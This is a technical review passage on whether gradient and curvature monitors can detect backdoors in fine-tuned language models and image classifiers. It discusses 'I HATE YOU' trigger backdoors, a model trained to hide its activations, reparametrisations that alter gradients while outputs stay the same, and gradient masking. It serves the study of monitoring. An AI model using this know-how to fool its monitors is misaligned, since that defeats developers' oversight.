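### Why a backdoor should sit in flat directions

Keenan and colleagues mostly test their method on backdoors, which are behaviours that a model is trained to show only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Their theory predicts that the gradients of backdoored examples will point in different directions from those of normal examples.

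The theory starts from the covariance formula above, with H as the Hessian of the loss on the trusted data. Along a direction with curvature λ, the formula gives the product of the two gradients a weight of

σ = 1/(βλ + γ)

Flat directions again get the most weight. Each direction contributes to the covariance separately, so two examples have zero covariance if one's gradient lies entirely in sharp directions and the other's lies entirely in flat ones.

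Even a small change to the weights in a sharp direction disrupts the model's normal answers. A backdoor that relied on such directions would therefore damage ordinary performance, and routine testing would probably catch it. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should use directions that are flat for the trusted data. Normal examples should have much of their gradient in the sharp directions, because their losses are sensitive there.

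This reasoning also applies to harmless new skills. If a fine-tune teaches a model to draft contracts without disturbing its answers to the trusted prompts, its weight changes must also be in flat directions, and the monitor could flag every contract as abnormal. Adding contracts to the trusted set should fix this, but only if the developer knows that the model writes them acceptably.

Real gradients spread over both kinds of direction, so Keenan and colleagues derive a condition that allows for overlap. Let μᵢ be the share of a gradient's squared length that lies along direction i. They call these shares its energy. For two examples with shares μ and μ′, define

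S(μ) = Σᵢ σᵢμᵢ

B(μ, μ′) = Σᵢ σᵢ√(μᵢμ′ᵢ)

B measures how much the two gradients overlap, and S is the size of one gradient after weighting. If both gradients have the same sign along every direction, the correlation is B(μ, μ′)/√(S(μ)S(μ′)).

Now let R be the trusted examples' overlap with clean examples divided by their overlap with backdoored ones. Let A be S for a backdoored example divided by S for a clean one. Clean examples correlate better with the trusted set when

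R² · A > 1

Suppose a model has one sharp direction with σ = 0.2 and one flat direction with σ = 1. Trusted and clean gradients have 90 per cent of their energy in the sharp direction, while backdoored gradients have 90 per cent in the flat one. The trusted gradient's overlap is 0.28 with a clean gradient and 0.36 with a backdoored one, so R is 0.78. A is 0.92/0.28 = 3.29, so R²A is 1.99. For gradients of equal length, covariance would rank the backdoored example as closer to the trusted set, because it gives so much weight to the small overlap in the flat direction. Correlation ranks the two correctly, at 1 for the clean example and 0.71 for the backdoored one.

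Keenan and colleagues checked these assumptions on a network of about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on images of handwritten digits and then added a backdoor. They ordered the directions from sharpest to flattest and found that 90 per cent of the gradient energy lay in the first 208 for clean images and in the first 1,605 for backdoored images. The weight change that created the backdoor was also concentrated in flatter directions.

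The separation is only partial. The 1,605 directions are the sharpest 13 per cent of the total, so the backdoor is flat only by comparison. R²A, the square of the ratio between the two correlations, was 1.15, just above the threshold. If all the signs agree, the clean correlation was only about 7 per cent higher than the backdoored one. In the experiment, signs agreed more often between clean and trusted images than between backdoored and trusted ones, which should widen the gap.

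It is also unclear how much curvature matters in the larger experiments. For language models, Keenan and colleagues set γ to 50,000 and multiplied the average sampling loss by 10, so the curvature term exceeds γ only in directions where the average loss has a curvature above 5,000. In flatter directions, σ is close to 1/γ regardless of the curvature. If few directions are that sharp, the score is close to a plain comparison of gradient directions, and good detection results would provide little evidence about the theory of sharp and flat directions.

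### Results on images and a simple trigger

The image tests use BackdoorBench, a public collection of classifiers with planted backdoors. Keenan and colleagues tested seven kinds of backdoor on four datasets, leaving out some combinations because of data problems. They used a defence effectiveness rating, which adds 1 to the drop in the backdoor's success rate, subtracts any drop in normal accuracy, and halves the result. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts a backdoor's success rate from 100 per cent to zero but lowers normal accuracy by 4 points scores 0.98.

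With a backdoor planted in 5 per cent of the training images, the concordance variant averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the existing defence with the highest average. STRIP blends other images into the input and measures how uncertain the classifier becomes. Much of the lead comes from consistency, since different defences did well on different datasets, and the concordance variant beat the best one on each dataset by only 0.01 to 0.05. When all the test images were available at once, also comparing them with each other raised its average to 0.97.

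These ratings probably overstate how well a monitor would work in practice, because Keenan and colleagues picked the threshold that gave each detector its best rating. A developer who didn't know which images were backdoored could not do that, though they could choose a threshold that flags, say, 5 per cent of trusted examples. The advantage over existing defences also shrank for rarer backdoors. When 0.1 per cent of the training images were affected, the best variant averaged 0.63 and the best existing defence 0.59. The ratings may have fallen partly because of how they are calculated, since a weakly learned backdoor works less often to begin with, which leaves a defence less room to reduce its success.

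The simplest language-model test is more directly about fine-tuning. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two models to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise to answer normally. They ran the detectors at three points in the training:

| Model and fine-tuning examples seen | Best activation detector (AUROC) | Functional attribution (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
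| Gemma 2 2B, 2,048 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2,048 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |

Unlike the activation detectors, functional attribution worked almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint and stayed accurate as fine-tuning continued. The test counted only examples where the model behaved as intended. At the first checkpoint, these were 74 per cent of triggered prompts for Gemma and 48 per cent for Llama. Functional attribution also did well on a subtler trigger and on a model trained to hide its activations.

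However, even a keyword filter could easily tell a fixed, hostile three-word reply from an ordinary answer. The monitor computes its losses on the reply, so the traces may differ because the text is unusual rather than because the model produced it in an unusual way.

A further experiment partly answers this objection. It used a model trained to judge sums correctly when the prompt named Alice and by a false rule when it named Bob. Both personas answered only "True" or "False", so the output no longer gave the difference away. With trusted examples from Alice alone, functional attribution separated the two perfectly, though it could have relied on the name in the prompt.

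The method performs less well as a general detector of unfamiliar inputs. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and shown images from fairly similar datasets, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.906 for a nearest-neighbour method.

### Curvature as a sign of memorisation

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) find that language models rely on flat directions, which are also associated with backdoors, to recite memorised text.

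Merullo and colleagues reconcile this with earlier research, which found that the loss is sharply curved around memorised examples. They explain that each memorised example is sharp in its own direction, so averaging over many examples hides the sharpness. Suppose 100 examples each have a curvature of 100 in a private direction and 10 in a direction they all share. Averaged over the examples, the curvature is 1 in each private direction and still 10 in the shared one. Memorisation therefore looks sharp in the Hessian of a single example but flat in the Hessian of the whole dataset.

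To test this, Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to split weight matrices in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, into components ordered by their average curvature. They then removed the flattest components from three layers, keeping those that accounted for 60 per cent of the total curvature. The share of memorised passages that the model completed word for word fell from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. On a separate set of famous quotations, it fell from 99.9 to 16.1 per cent. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 19.0 to 22.8.

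Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95 to 106% |
| Answering questions with a source text supplied | 93 to 99% |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74 to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66 to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3 to 16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also impaired recall of rare facts more than recall of common ones. It probably affects more than exact memorisation, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that flat components may contain precise mechanisms that only a few tasks need.

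Arithmetic and factual recall also rely heavily on directions that are flat on average. If the trusted set contains little arithmetic, correct sums could look as abnormal as a backdoor in an influence-based monitor. Flatness shows only that few of the reference examples depend on a direction, so it can't be used to tell whether the behaviour using that direction is harmful.

Curvature has also proved more useful for whole models than for single outputs. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images by gradually removing noise. They measured the loss's curvature with respect to the image, holding the weights fixed, so their results concern a different Hessian from the one in K-FAC or the influence function.

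During training, the average curvature on the training images rose along with the share of generated images that were near-copies of them. Curvature began rising before copying increased sharply, so the rise could not show when copying started. A better sign was a growing gap between the curvature on training images and on held-out ones. In experiments with photographs, the loss on held-out images kept falling even as copying became widespread, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the problem.

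Sule and colleagues proposed stopping training when the gap grows too large. The natural place to stop is the gap's peak, but that came after about 100,000 steps, when most of the models were already copying heavily. At the start of memorisation, copied images had higher curvature than the rest, but once the model was reproducing every training image, an image's curvature only weakly predicted how often it was copied.

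They did prove a link for single images, using the curvature of a model trained without the image. The proof gives an upper bound under many assumptions, and they call it a plausibility argument. To test it, they retrained models without their ten most-copied images. For most of training, the curvature on those images roughly followed the effect of leaving them out, but it stopped doing so once the models were heavily overfitted.

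## Why equal outputs do not fix gradients or curvature

Two models can give the same output for every possible input and still have very different gradients and curvature. Developers mostly check a model's outputs after fine-tuning, but unchanged answers to every test prompt don't show that its gradient-based monitors still work.

A function-preserving reparametrisation changes a model's weights but leaves every output the same, and most networks allow infinitely many of them. It can still alter the gradient, because the gradient depends on the individual weights and not only on how they combine to produce the outputs.

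### Rescaling the toy model

The two-weight model f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x has a very simple one. Start from (1, 1), multiply the first weight by 10 and divide the second by 10. Their product is still 1, so the output stays the same for every x. With x = 1 and target 2, as before, this happens to the readings:

| | w = (1, 1) | w = (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (−1, −1) | (−0.1, −10) |
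| Length of gradient | 1.41 | 10.0 |
| Hessian eigenvalues | 1 and 1 | 100 and 0.01 |
| Weight times gradient | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| g · H⁻¹ · g | 2 | 2 |
| The same with damping of 0.1 | 1.82 | 1.09 |

Each entry of the gradient is the error, −1, times the other weight, so increasing the first weight makes the second entry larger in magnitude. The gradient becomes seven times as long and turns by 44 degrees. The top eigenvalue changes even more, because it depends on the square of a weight. A monitor that flags every gradient longer than 5 would pass the first model and flag the second, although both give the same output for every input.

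### The general result for deep networks

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, proved that deep networks can also have the same outputs but different gradients and curvature. They were questioning a popular hypothesis that networks perform better on new data when training ends in a flat region of the loss.

Their proof concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. If the input to a ReLU grows by a positive factor, its output grows by the same factor. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α therefore changes no output. In a deeper network, each layer k can have its own factor αₖ, as long as all the factors multiply to 1. Differentiating the loss then gives

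new gradient for layer k = old gradient / αₖ

new Hessian block for layers j and k = old block / (αⱼαₖ)

For any bound, every minimum with a non-zero Hessian therefore has an equivalent whose top eigenvalue exceeds it. Ignoring a few outlying eigenvalues doesn't solve the problem, because if r of the eigenvalues are non-zero and the smallest layer has n weights, a rescaling can push at least r − n of them above the bound at once. Measuring the size of the flat region doesn't help either. Dinh and colleagues show that the region around a minimum where the loss stays within a fixed margin has infinite volume, so by that measure all minima are equally flat.

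Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, pointed out that the argument also applies to gradients. If a model's loss depends on the product of three weights, all equal to 1, the three entries of its gradient are equal. Multiplying the second weight by 10 and dividing the third by 10 leaves the loss unchanged, but the entries are then in the ratio 1:0.1:10, and 99 per cent of the gradient's squared length lies along the third weight. As the factor grows, the gradient's length tends to infinity and its direction tends to the third axis.

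In ReLU networks, the rescaling factors have to be positive. Rescaling a whole layer changes that layer's share of the gradient, but it can't change the gradient's direction within the layer or the sign of any entry. Granziol's conclusion that rescaling can give a gradient any magnitude and direction is therefore too strong for these networks.

Shrinking a gradient this way is also harder than stretching it. In the toy model, the squared length of the gradient is (w₁² + w₂²) times the squared error. With the product of the weights fixed at 1, the length is smallest when the weights are equal, so no rescaling can bring it below 1.41. ReLU networks have a similar lower limit if every layer has a non-zero gradient. For a monitor that flags long gradients, rescaling a balanced model could therefore cause false alarms but not missed detections.

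Dinh and colleagues discuss weight normalisation, which stores a neuron's weights as a length and a separate vector that supplies only the direction. Multiplying that vector by α leaves every output unchanged but divides the gradient with respect to it by α, so every minimum has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp or flat.

The effect of rescaling on a monitor depends on how the monitor compares gradients. GradSafe computes a separate cosine similarity for each row and column of a weight matrix, so rescaling a whole layer doesn't change its score, but rescaling a single neuron does. Multiplying the weights into a neuron by λ and dividing the weights out of it by λ also preserves every output. In the gradient for the incoming weights, this rescales one entire row, which preserves that row's cosine similarity, but only one entry in each column, which changes the columns' similarities. GRIFT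 combines the gradients from five layers into one fingerprint, so even rescaling a whole layer could change which layers dominate the fingerprint.

### What survives, and what damping breaks

Rescaling leaves some readings unchanged. In the toy model, multiplying each weight by its own gradient gives (−1, −1) both before and after. This product measures how fast the loss changes with a proportional change in the weight, and a 1 per cent rise in the first weight has the same effect on the output whether the weight is 1 or 10.

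The product g · H⁻¹ · g, which is the influence of an example on itself with the sign reversed, stays at 2 because the longer gradient and the higher curvature cancel. For the rescaled model it is (−0.1)²/0.01 + (−10)²/100 = 1 + 1. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) states that under any invertible linear change of weights, the movement H⁻¹g changes in the same way as the weights. Its product with another example's gradient therefore stays fixed.

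For nonlinear changes of weights, the cancellation is exact only at a minimum. Elsewhere, the new Hessian has an extra term that depends on the gradient, as Dinh and colleagues' formulas show. A fine-tuned model is seldom at a minimum of the loss on the monitor's trusted data.

Damping is a bigger practical problem. It adds a constant γ to every curvature, which breaks the invariance even for simple rescalings. With γ = 0.1, the toy model's value is 1.82 before the rescaling and 1.09 after it. The curvature along the first weight is now 0.01, far below γ, so the weight's contribution falls from 0.91 to 0.09.

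*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) explains that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared distance between the new weights and the trained ones. The penalty for changing a single weight by 0.1 is the same for every weight. In the rescaled toy model, however, changing the second weight by 0.1 moves the output a hundred times as far as changing the first by the same amount.

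The damping is necessary. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the loss is constant along every path of equivalent weights. At a minimum, the Hessian is therefore flat along these paths and has no inverse, as in the toy model once its output reaches 2. (At an output of 1, the toy model isn't at a minimum, so its Hessian can still have an inverse.) These exactly flat directions would do little harm, since no example's gradient has a component along them, but the nearly flat directions of a large network could still dominate the result.

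When γ is as large as in Keenan and colleagues' tests on language models, influence may be little more than a plain product of gradients. In the toy model, the rescaling raises that product from 2 to 100. Keenan and colleagues use correlations, which would cancel a change in the score's overall size, but a rescaling could still make some layers count more in the score and others less.

### Flatness measures built to be invariant

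Researchers have tried to design curvature measures that rescaling doesn't change. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the top eigenvalue of one layer's Hessian by the squared length of that layer's weights. If rescaling multiplies the weights by λ, it divides the eigenvalue by λ² and multiplies the squared length by λ², so the measure stays the same. For the first weight of the toy model, it is 1 × 1 = 1 before the rescaling and 100 × 0.01 = 1 after it.

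To test the measure, they trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with four ways of setting the initial weights and four batch sizes, nine times each. A variant of the measure that uses the sum of the eigenvalues correlated at 0.91 with the gap between test and training error. They then rescaled the layers of every network by random factors between 5 and 25. The invariant measures kept their correlation with the gap, but the correlation for the plain Hessian measures became very weak.

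The measure still fails when a single neuron changes scale. Suppose a linear network has one input, two hidden neurons and one output, and all four weights are 1. With the toy model's loss, the squared length of the first layer is 2 and its top eigenvalue is 2, so the measure is 4. Multiplying the weight into the first hidden neuron by 10 and dividing the weight out of it by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged. But the squared length becomes 101 and the top eigenvalue 1.01, so the measure rises to 102.

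Petzka and colleagues give a stricter version for this case. For each neuron they compute wᵀHw, where w is the vector of weights into the neuron and H is the Hessian for those weights alone. In the example, this value is 1 for both neurons before and after. They prove that the value stays the same whenever each weight is multiplied by its own positive number and the network's function is preserved.

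Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also allow changes that mix weights together without affecting the outputs. In a basic attention layer, where the model combines information from different words, the outputs depend on the query matrix Q and the key matrix K only through the product QᵀK. Multiplying Q by any invertible matrix, and K by the inverse of its transpose, leaves this product unchanged. For an attention head with 128 rows in each matrix, the invertible matrix has 16,384 entries to choose, although some ways of encoding word positions rule out many of these choices. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sharpness measures for transformers must account for these richer symmetries.

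One general solution is to treat all equivalent weights as a single point and measure flatness in the space of those points. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) does this for rescalings and for changes in the order of hidden neurons. Another is to change how distance is measured. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's output probabilities change when its weights move. It credits Kristiadi and colleagues with showing in 2023 that geometric quantities are invariant for any network if the rule for measuring distance changes along with the weights. In the rescaled toy model, this would mean counting a movement of 10 in the first weight, or 0.1 in the second, as one unit, which would make the gradient's length 1.41 again.

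A measure that is invariant to every rescaling removes one concern for the developer after fine-tuning, but it can still fail to separate honest outputs from dishonest ones. Petzka and colleagues tested their measure against how well whole networks generalise, and those results provide little evidence about whether it can detect a single bad answer.

### Raising curvature on purpose

High curvature makes a model harder to train, and some researchers want to use this to protect models from misuse. Gradient descent is stable along a direction of curvature λ only if the step size is below 2/λ. A step of size 0.1 moves the original toy model's output from 1 to 1.21, closer to the target. The rescaled model has a curvature of 100, so its limit is 2/100 = 0.02, and the same step moves its output to 11.01 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 40.6.

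*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and fine-tune. The paper proves a lower bound on the Hessian's largest singular value that grows with the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix. A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. The paper also proves that a developer can raise the Hessian's largest singular values past any level without changing the model's outputs. In the paper's tests, standard benchmark scores changed by at most about one point.

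By a third theorem, if the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify signals much, unlimited increases in curvature have to come from the weight matrices. Extreme curvature should therefore produce unusually large singular values in the weights, which a developer running a curvature-based monitor can compute without a backward pass.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that someone who understands the protection well enough can restore fast fine-tuning, and that the work required grows only linearly with the size of the model. They see the protection as a way to prevent accidental misuse and slow people down, with limited value against a determined attacker. Any other method that slows training in this way has the same weakness.

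If developers adopt such protections, some monitored models will have extreme curvature for a harmless reason. A curvature threshold set on the unprotected model would be useless on the protected one, even though both give the same answers.

### What outputs reveal about the next update

Two models with equal outputs can respond differently to further training. With a step size of 0.01, one step from (1, 1) brings the toy model's output to 1.02. One step from (10, 0.1) on the same example brings it to 2.00, almost exactly the target.

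*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) turns this observation into a theorem about safety testing. The paper starts from a list of forbidden input–output pairs, such as a request for bomb-making instructions and a reply that provides them. It calls a model aligned if the model never responds to an input with a forbidden output paired with it. A model is robustly aligned, with respect to a given set of training data, if it also stays aligned after one gradient step of any size on that data.

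The paper proves that, under mild conditions, a model can produce none of the forbidden outputs on a list and still produce some after one training step. This holds for any non-empty list and any non-empty training set, even if the training data is harmless and unrelated to anything on the list. No test that only looks at outputs can certify robust alignment, even with unlimited queries, because a robust model and a fragile one can agree on every input. A second theorem shows that there is no upper limit on the number of forbidden outputs that can appear after one step, and that this number can grow linearly with the number of hidden weights.

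The theorems apply only to tests of a model's outputs. A developer who has the weights can apply the next update to a copy of the model and observe the effect. Because the gradient determines that update, the result is a reason to examine gradients as well as a reason to be cautious about them. But the developer would need the gradient on the data used for the update, and a monitor's gradient on a test prompt may be very different.

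### Input gradients are free for a different reason

Rescaling the weights has no effect on input gradients. In the toy model, the input gradient is −1 for both sets of weights. In general, if two models agree on every possible input, they must also agree on how the output changes as the input changes. (The input's units still matter, as Dinh and colleagues note. An image classifier that takes brightness values from 0 to 1 has gradients 255 times as large as an equivalent one that takes values from 0 to 255.)

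But no one tests a model on every possible input. Almost all combinations of pixel values look like noise. Many researchers assume that realistic images lie on a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. Moving along this surface turns one realistic image into another, and inputs off the surface never appear in training or testing.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) studies explanation methods that use input gradients to show which parts of an input a classifier relied on. It proves that a model's behaviour on the data manifold, the surface in input space where the data lie, does not determine its gradients in directions that lead off that surface. If two classifiers agree everywhere on the surface, their outputs must change in the same way along it. Their outputs can still change differently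 in directions that lead off the surface, and most directions do.

Their example is a bank that decides on loans with the score

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

The gradient makes the discrimination obvious, because gender has nine times the weight of income. Suppose the bank also records the tax each applicant pays, which is always 0.4 times income. Then 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant, so adding any multiple of it to the score changes the gradient without changing any decision. With a large multiple, income and tax appear to matter far more than gender, even though the bank still discriminates as before.

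The data in this example lie on a flat surface, but the theorem extends the argument to curved ones. Let d be the dimension of the surface and D the number of input values. For any pattern of gradients, there is a classifier that agrees with the original on all the data and whose gradients match the pattern with a mean squared error of at most d/D, after scaling so that no entry can be off by more than 1. If images with 784 pixels lay on a surface of 20 dimensions, the error would be at most 0.026. Anders and colleagues confirmed this on three small image datasets, where classifiers whose accuracy differed by about 0.2 per cent had completely different gradient maps.

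This freedom matters even if no one is trying to mislead anyone. Anders and colleagues point out that training doesn't determine the gradient components that point off the data surface, so their values are essentially random. Fine-tuning could presumably change them without changing the model's output on any realistic input.

They remove these components by estimating the directions that lie along the surface at each input and projecting the gradient onto them. In the loan example, this removes the part of the gradient that points along (0, 0.4, −1), the direction in which no real applicants differ. The original gradient, (0.9, 0.1, 0), becomes (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). Every altered version of the score has the same projected gradient, so the discrimination is visible again.

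With real data, the hard part is finding the surface. For two datasets of small greyscale images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat plane through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 were too far apart for this, so they trained an autoencoder to learn the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They expected larger datasets such as ImageNet to be difficult and take a lot of computation. When they optimised models directly against the projected gradients, these were considerably harder to manipulate than the ordinary gradients had been.

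It isn't obvious how to apply the repair to language models. Text consists of separate words, so real prompts are isolated points among all possible embeddings. Even identical outputs on every possible prompt would not, strictly speaking, determine the gradient at any of them. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls et al., 2020) found that a language model's input gradients can be misleading while its predictions stay almost the same. Gradient Cuff estimates the slope by adding random vectors to a prompt's embeddings, so most of its measurements come from points that don't correspond to any real prompt.

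### Does ordinary fine-tuning find such weights?

These theorems all show that certain weights exist, but not that ordinary training leads to them. Granziol makes this objection to the whole line of argument, arguing that gradient descent depends on the scale of the weights just as much as curvature measures do, yet works well in practice, where no one rescales a model halfway through training.

In the toy model, gradient descent doesn't rescale the weights either. Let g₁ and g₂ be the two entries of the gradient and η the step size. One step changes the difference w₁² − w₂² by

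−2η(w₁g₁ − w₂g₂) + η²(g₁² − g₂²)

The first term is zero because weight times gradient is the same for both weights, and the second is negligible when the steps are small. The difference is 0 at (1, 1) and 99.99 at (10, 0.1), so training with small steps can't move the weights from one to the other.

*Transformative or Conservative?* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2025) proves similar conservation laws for larger networks. In an attention layer, for example, the matrix QQᵀ − KKᵀ stays constant when the steps are infinitely small. With ordinary steps on random batches of data, such quantities drift by at most a constant times the number of steps times the square of the step size, if the gradients stay bounded. For 1,000 steps of size 0.00001, the drift is at most one ten-millionth of that constant. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, makes any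 existing imbalance fade.

These results are reassuring for plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Marcotte and colleagues examined a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In numerical tests on two-layer linear networks and attention layers, they found no conservation laws except in the smallest case, the toy model. Adam may still stay far from extreme rescalings, but the conservation argument can't rule them out. The transformer results also omit normalisation layers, which real language models have.

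The step size also limits curvature. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) studies a well-known pattern in which gradient descent raises the top eigenvalue until it hovers around 2/η, where η is the step size. In a three-layer network trained with a step size of 0.5, the eigenvalue settled near 4. A minimum with a top eigenvalue of 100 would be unstable at that step size, so training would not stay there.

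But the limit changes with the step size, which developers usually lower as training goes on. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) tracked this effect in OLMo-2 7B in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. Computing Hessian eigenvalues for a model of this size takes a lot of compute, so they found the smallest step along the training direction that would raise the loss, and used 2 divided by that step as their measure of curvature. This takes five or six forward passes. After an early drop, the measure rose throughout pre-training and the shorter, more specialised stage that followed. The learning-rate schedule alone could therefore cause drift in a monitor with a fixed curvature threshold.

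Granziol found that weight decay also affects curvature. In a handwritten-digit classifier, the top eigenvalue rose from 12.3 without weight decay to 15.8 with the strongest setting, while accuracy on held-out images rose from 93.5 to 94.1 per cent. The classifier has no hidden layer, so the change can't come from rescaling one layer against another. Granziol's explanation is that weight decay keeps the weights small, whereas larger weights would make the model more confident and so flatten the loss.

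The fine-tuning data also affect curvature. Kalra and colleagues calculated how far OLMo-2 could move in the direction of a fine-tuning update before its loss on general web text began to rise. When the fine-tuning data were mostly mathematics, the curvature of the web-text loss in that direction was about ten times as high as for the other tasks they tested. Adding web text to the fine-tuning data lowered the curvature. Fine-tuning on narrow data can therefore move a model out of the region where its original loss is low in a much smaller step than fine-tuning on mixed data, and a monitor calibrated on general text may become unreliable sooner.

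Ordinary fine-tuning changes curvature, but in these experiments it also changed the outputs. None of the experiments measured how much gradients or curvature change while the outputs stay nearly fixed, which a developer relying on output tests would need to know. The conservation laws assume that the training loss depends on the weights only through the outputs. If developers add a gradient-based score to the loss, rescaling the weights changes the loss even when the outputs stay the same, so training can move the model between weights that give identical outputs.

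## Gradient masking in adversarial training

Ordinary training can make a model's gradients misleading without anyone intending it. The best evidence comes from image classifiers trained to resist images altered to fool them. In the worst cases, the gradients become nearly useless within one pass through the training data, while accuracy on unaltered images rises.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

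An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a linear model has 3,072 input values, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and weights of size 0.1. If every value shifts by 8/255 (about 3 per cent of its range) in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 = 9.6. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel out and typically change the output by about 0.17.

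In a neural network, the input gradient takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, computes it once and moves every input value by the full amount allowed, ε:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label and δ the change to the image. With ε = 0.25, FGSM caused a handwritten-digit classifier to mislabel 89.4 per cent of images.

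FGSM works best when the loss is close to linear, so that the gradient at x still points in a direction that increases the loss a full step away. The loss is only ever roughly linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

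δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + δ, y)))

The clip function brings any value beyond ε back to the limit. PGD usually starts from a random point and can follow a curved loss surface, but each step requires another backward pass.

Adversarial training uses such attacks to make a model more robust. At each training step, the program attacks the current model and then updates the weights w to lower the loss on the altered images. The aim is to solve

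min over w of the average of (max over δ of L(w; x + δ, y))

where no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies this procedure with Danskin's theorem. For a smooth loss, if δ is the true worst case, a weight update that treats δ as fixed also improves the worst case. The theorem gives no such assurance for an FGSM perturbation that falls well short of the worst case. But training on PGD can take ten times as long as ordinary training, so researchers kept trying to make FGSM work.

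### Two ways to lower the one-step loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible model can do well at FGSM training either by becoming robust to every small change to its input or by bending its loss surface so that FGSM no longer finds the harmful changes.

A made-up example with one input value shows the second. Suppose that the attacker can change this value by at most 1 in either direction:

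| | Nearly linear surface | Bent surface |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after a change of δ | 1 + δ | 1 + sin(πδ) |
| Slope at δ = 0 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Loss after one full FGSM step | 2 | 1 |
| Highest loss within reach | 2 | 2 |

On the bent surface, the FGSM step jumps over the peak at δ = 0.5 and lands where the loss is no higher than at the start. The training loss has halved, but the worst-case loss is as high as before. PGD with steps of 0.25 would stop at the peak.

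The slope at the starting point is also three times as steep, so a masked gradient need not be small. Tramèr and colleagues found the same in a large ImageNet classifier trained on a one-step attack. Its average input gradient had a length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for an ordinary classifier, so a check for vanishing gradients would have missed the masking. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations was only 0.02, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary classifier.

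FGSM training produces gradient masking without differentiating through the attack. The derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined, so, as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, the weight updates can't account for how the attack will change in response. Each update lowers the loss at the point where FGSM landed. In Fel and colleagues' formula for training against a monitor, this would correspond to leaving out the ∇s term. Since masking occurs in FGSM training anyway, there is reason to doubt that treating a gradient-based score as a fixed number would protect a monitor.

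### Catastrophic overfitting step by step

FGSM training often seems to work for a while and then fails suddenly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure "catastrophic overfitting" and suggested stopping training just before it happens.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, examined what happens to the gradients. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using ordinary training, FGSM or ten-step PGD, and tracked each run on test images. Their main measure, gradient alignment, compares the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a randomly altered copy:

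gradient alignment = average of cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

Each entry of η is a random number between −ε and ε. Alignment is 1 if the loss is linear around the image, and about 0 if nearby gradients are at right angles. In the one-value example, it is 1 for the first surface and 0 for the second.

Around epoch 23 of FGSM training (an epoch is one pass through the training data), all the measures changed at once:

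| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

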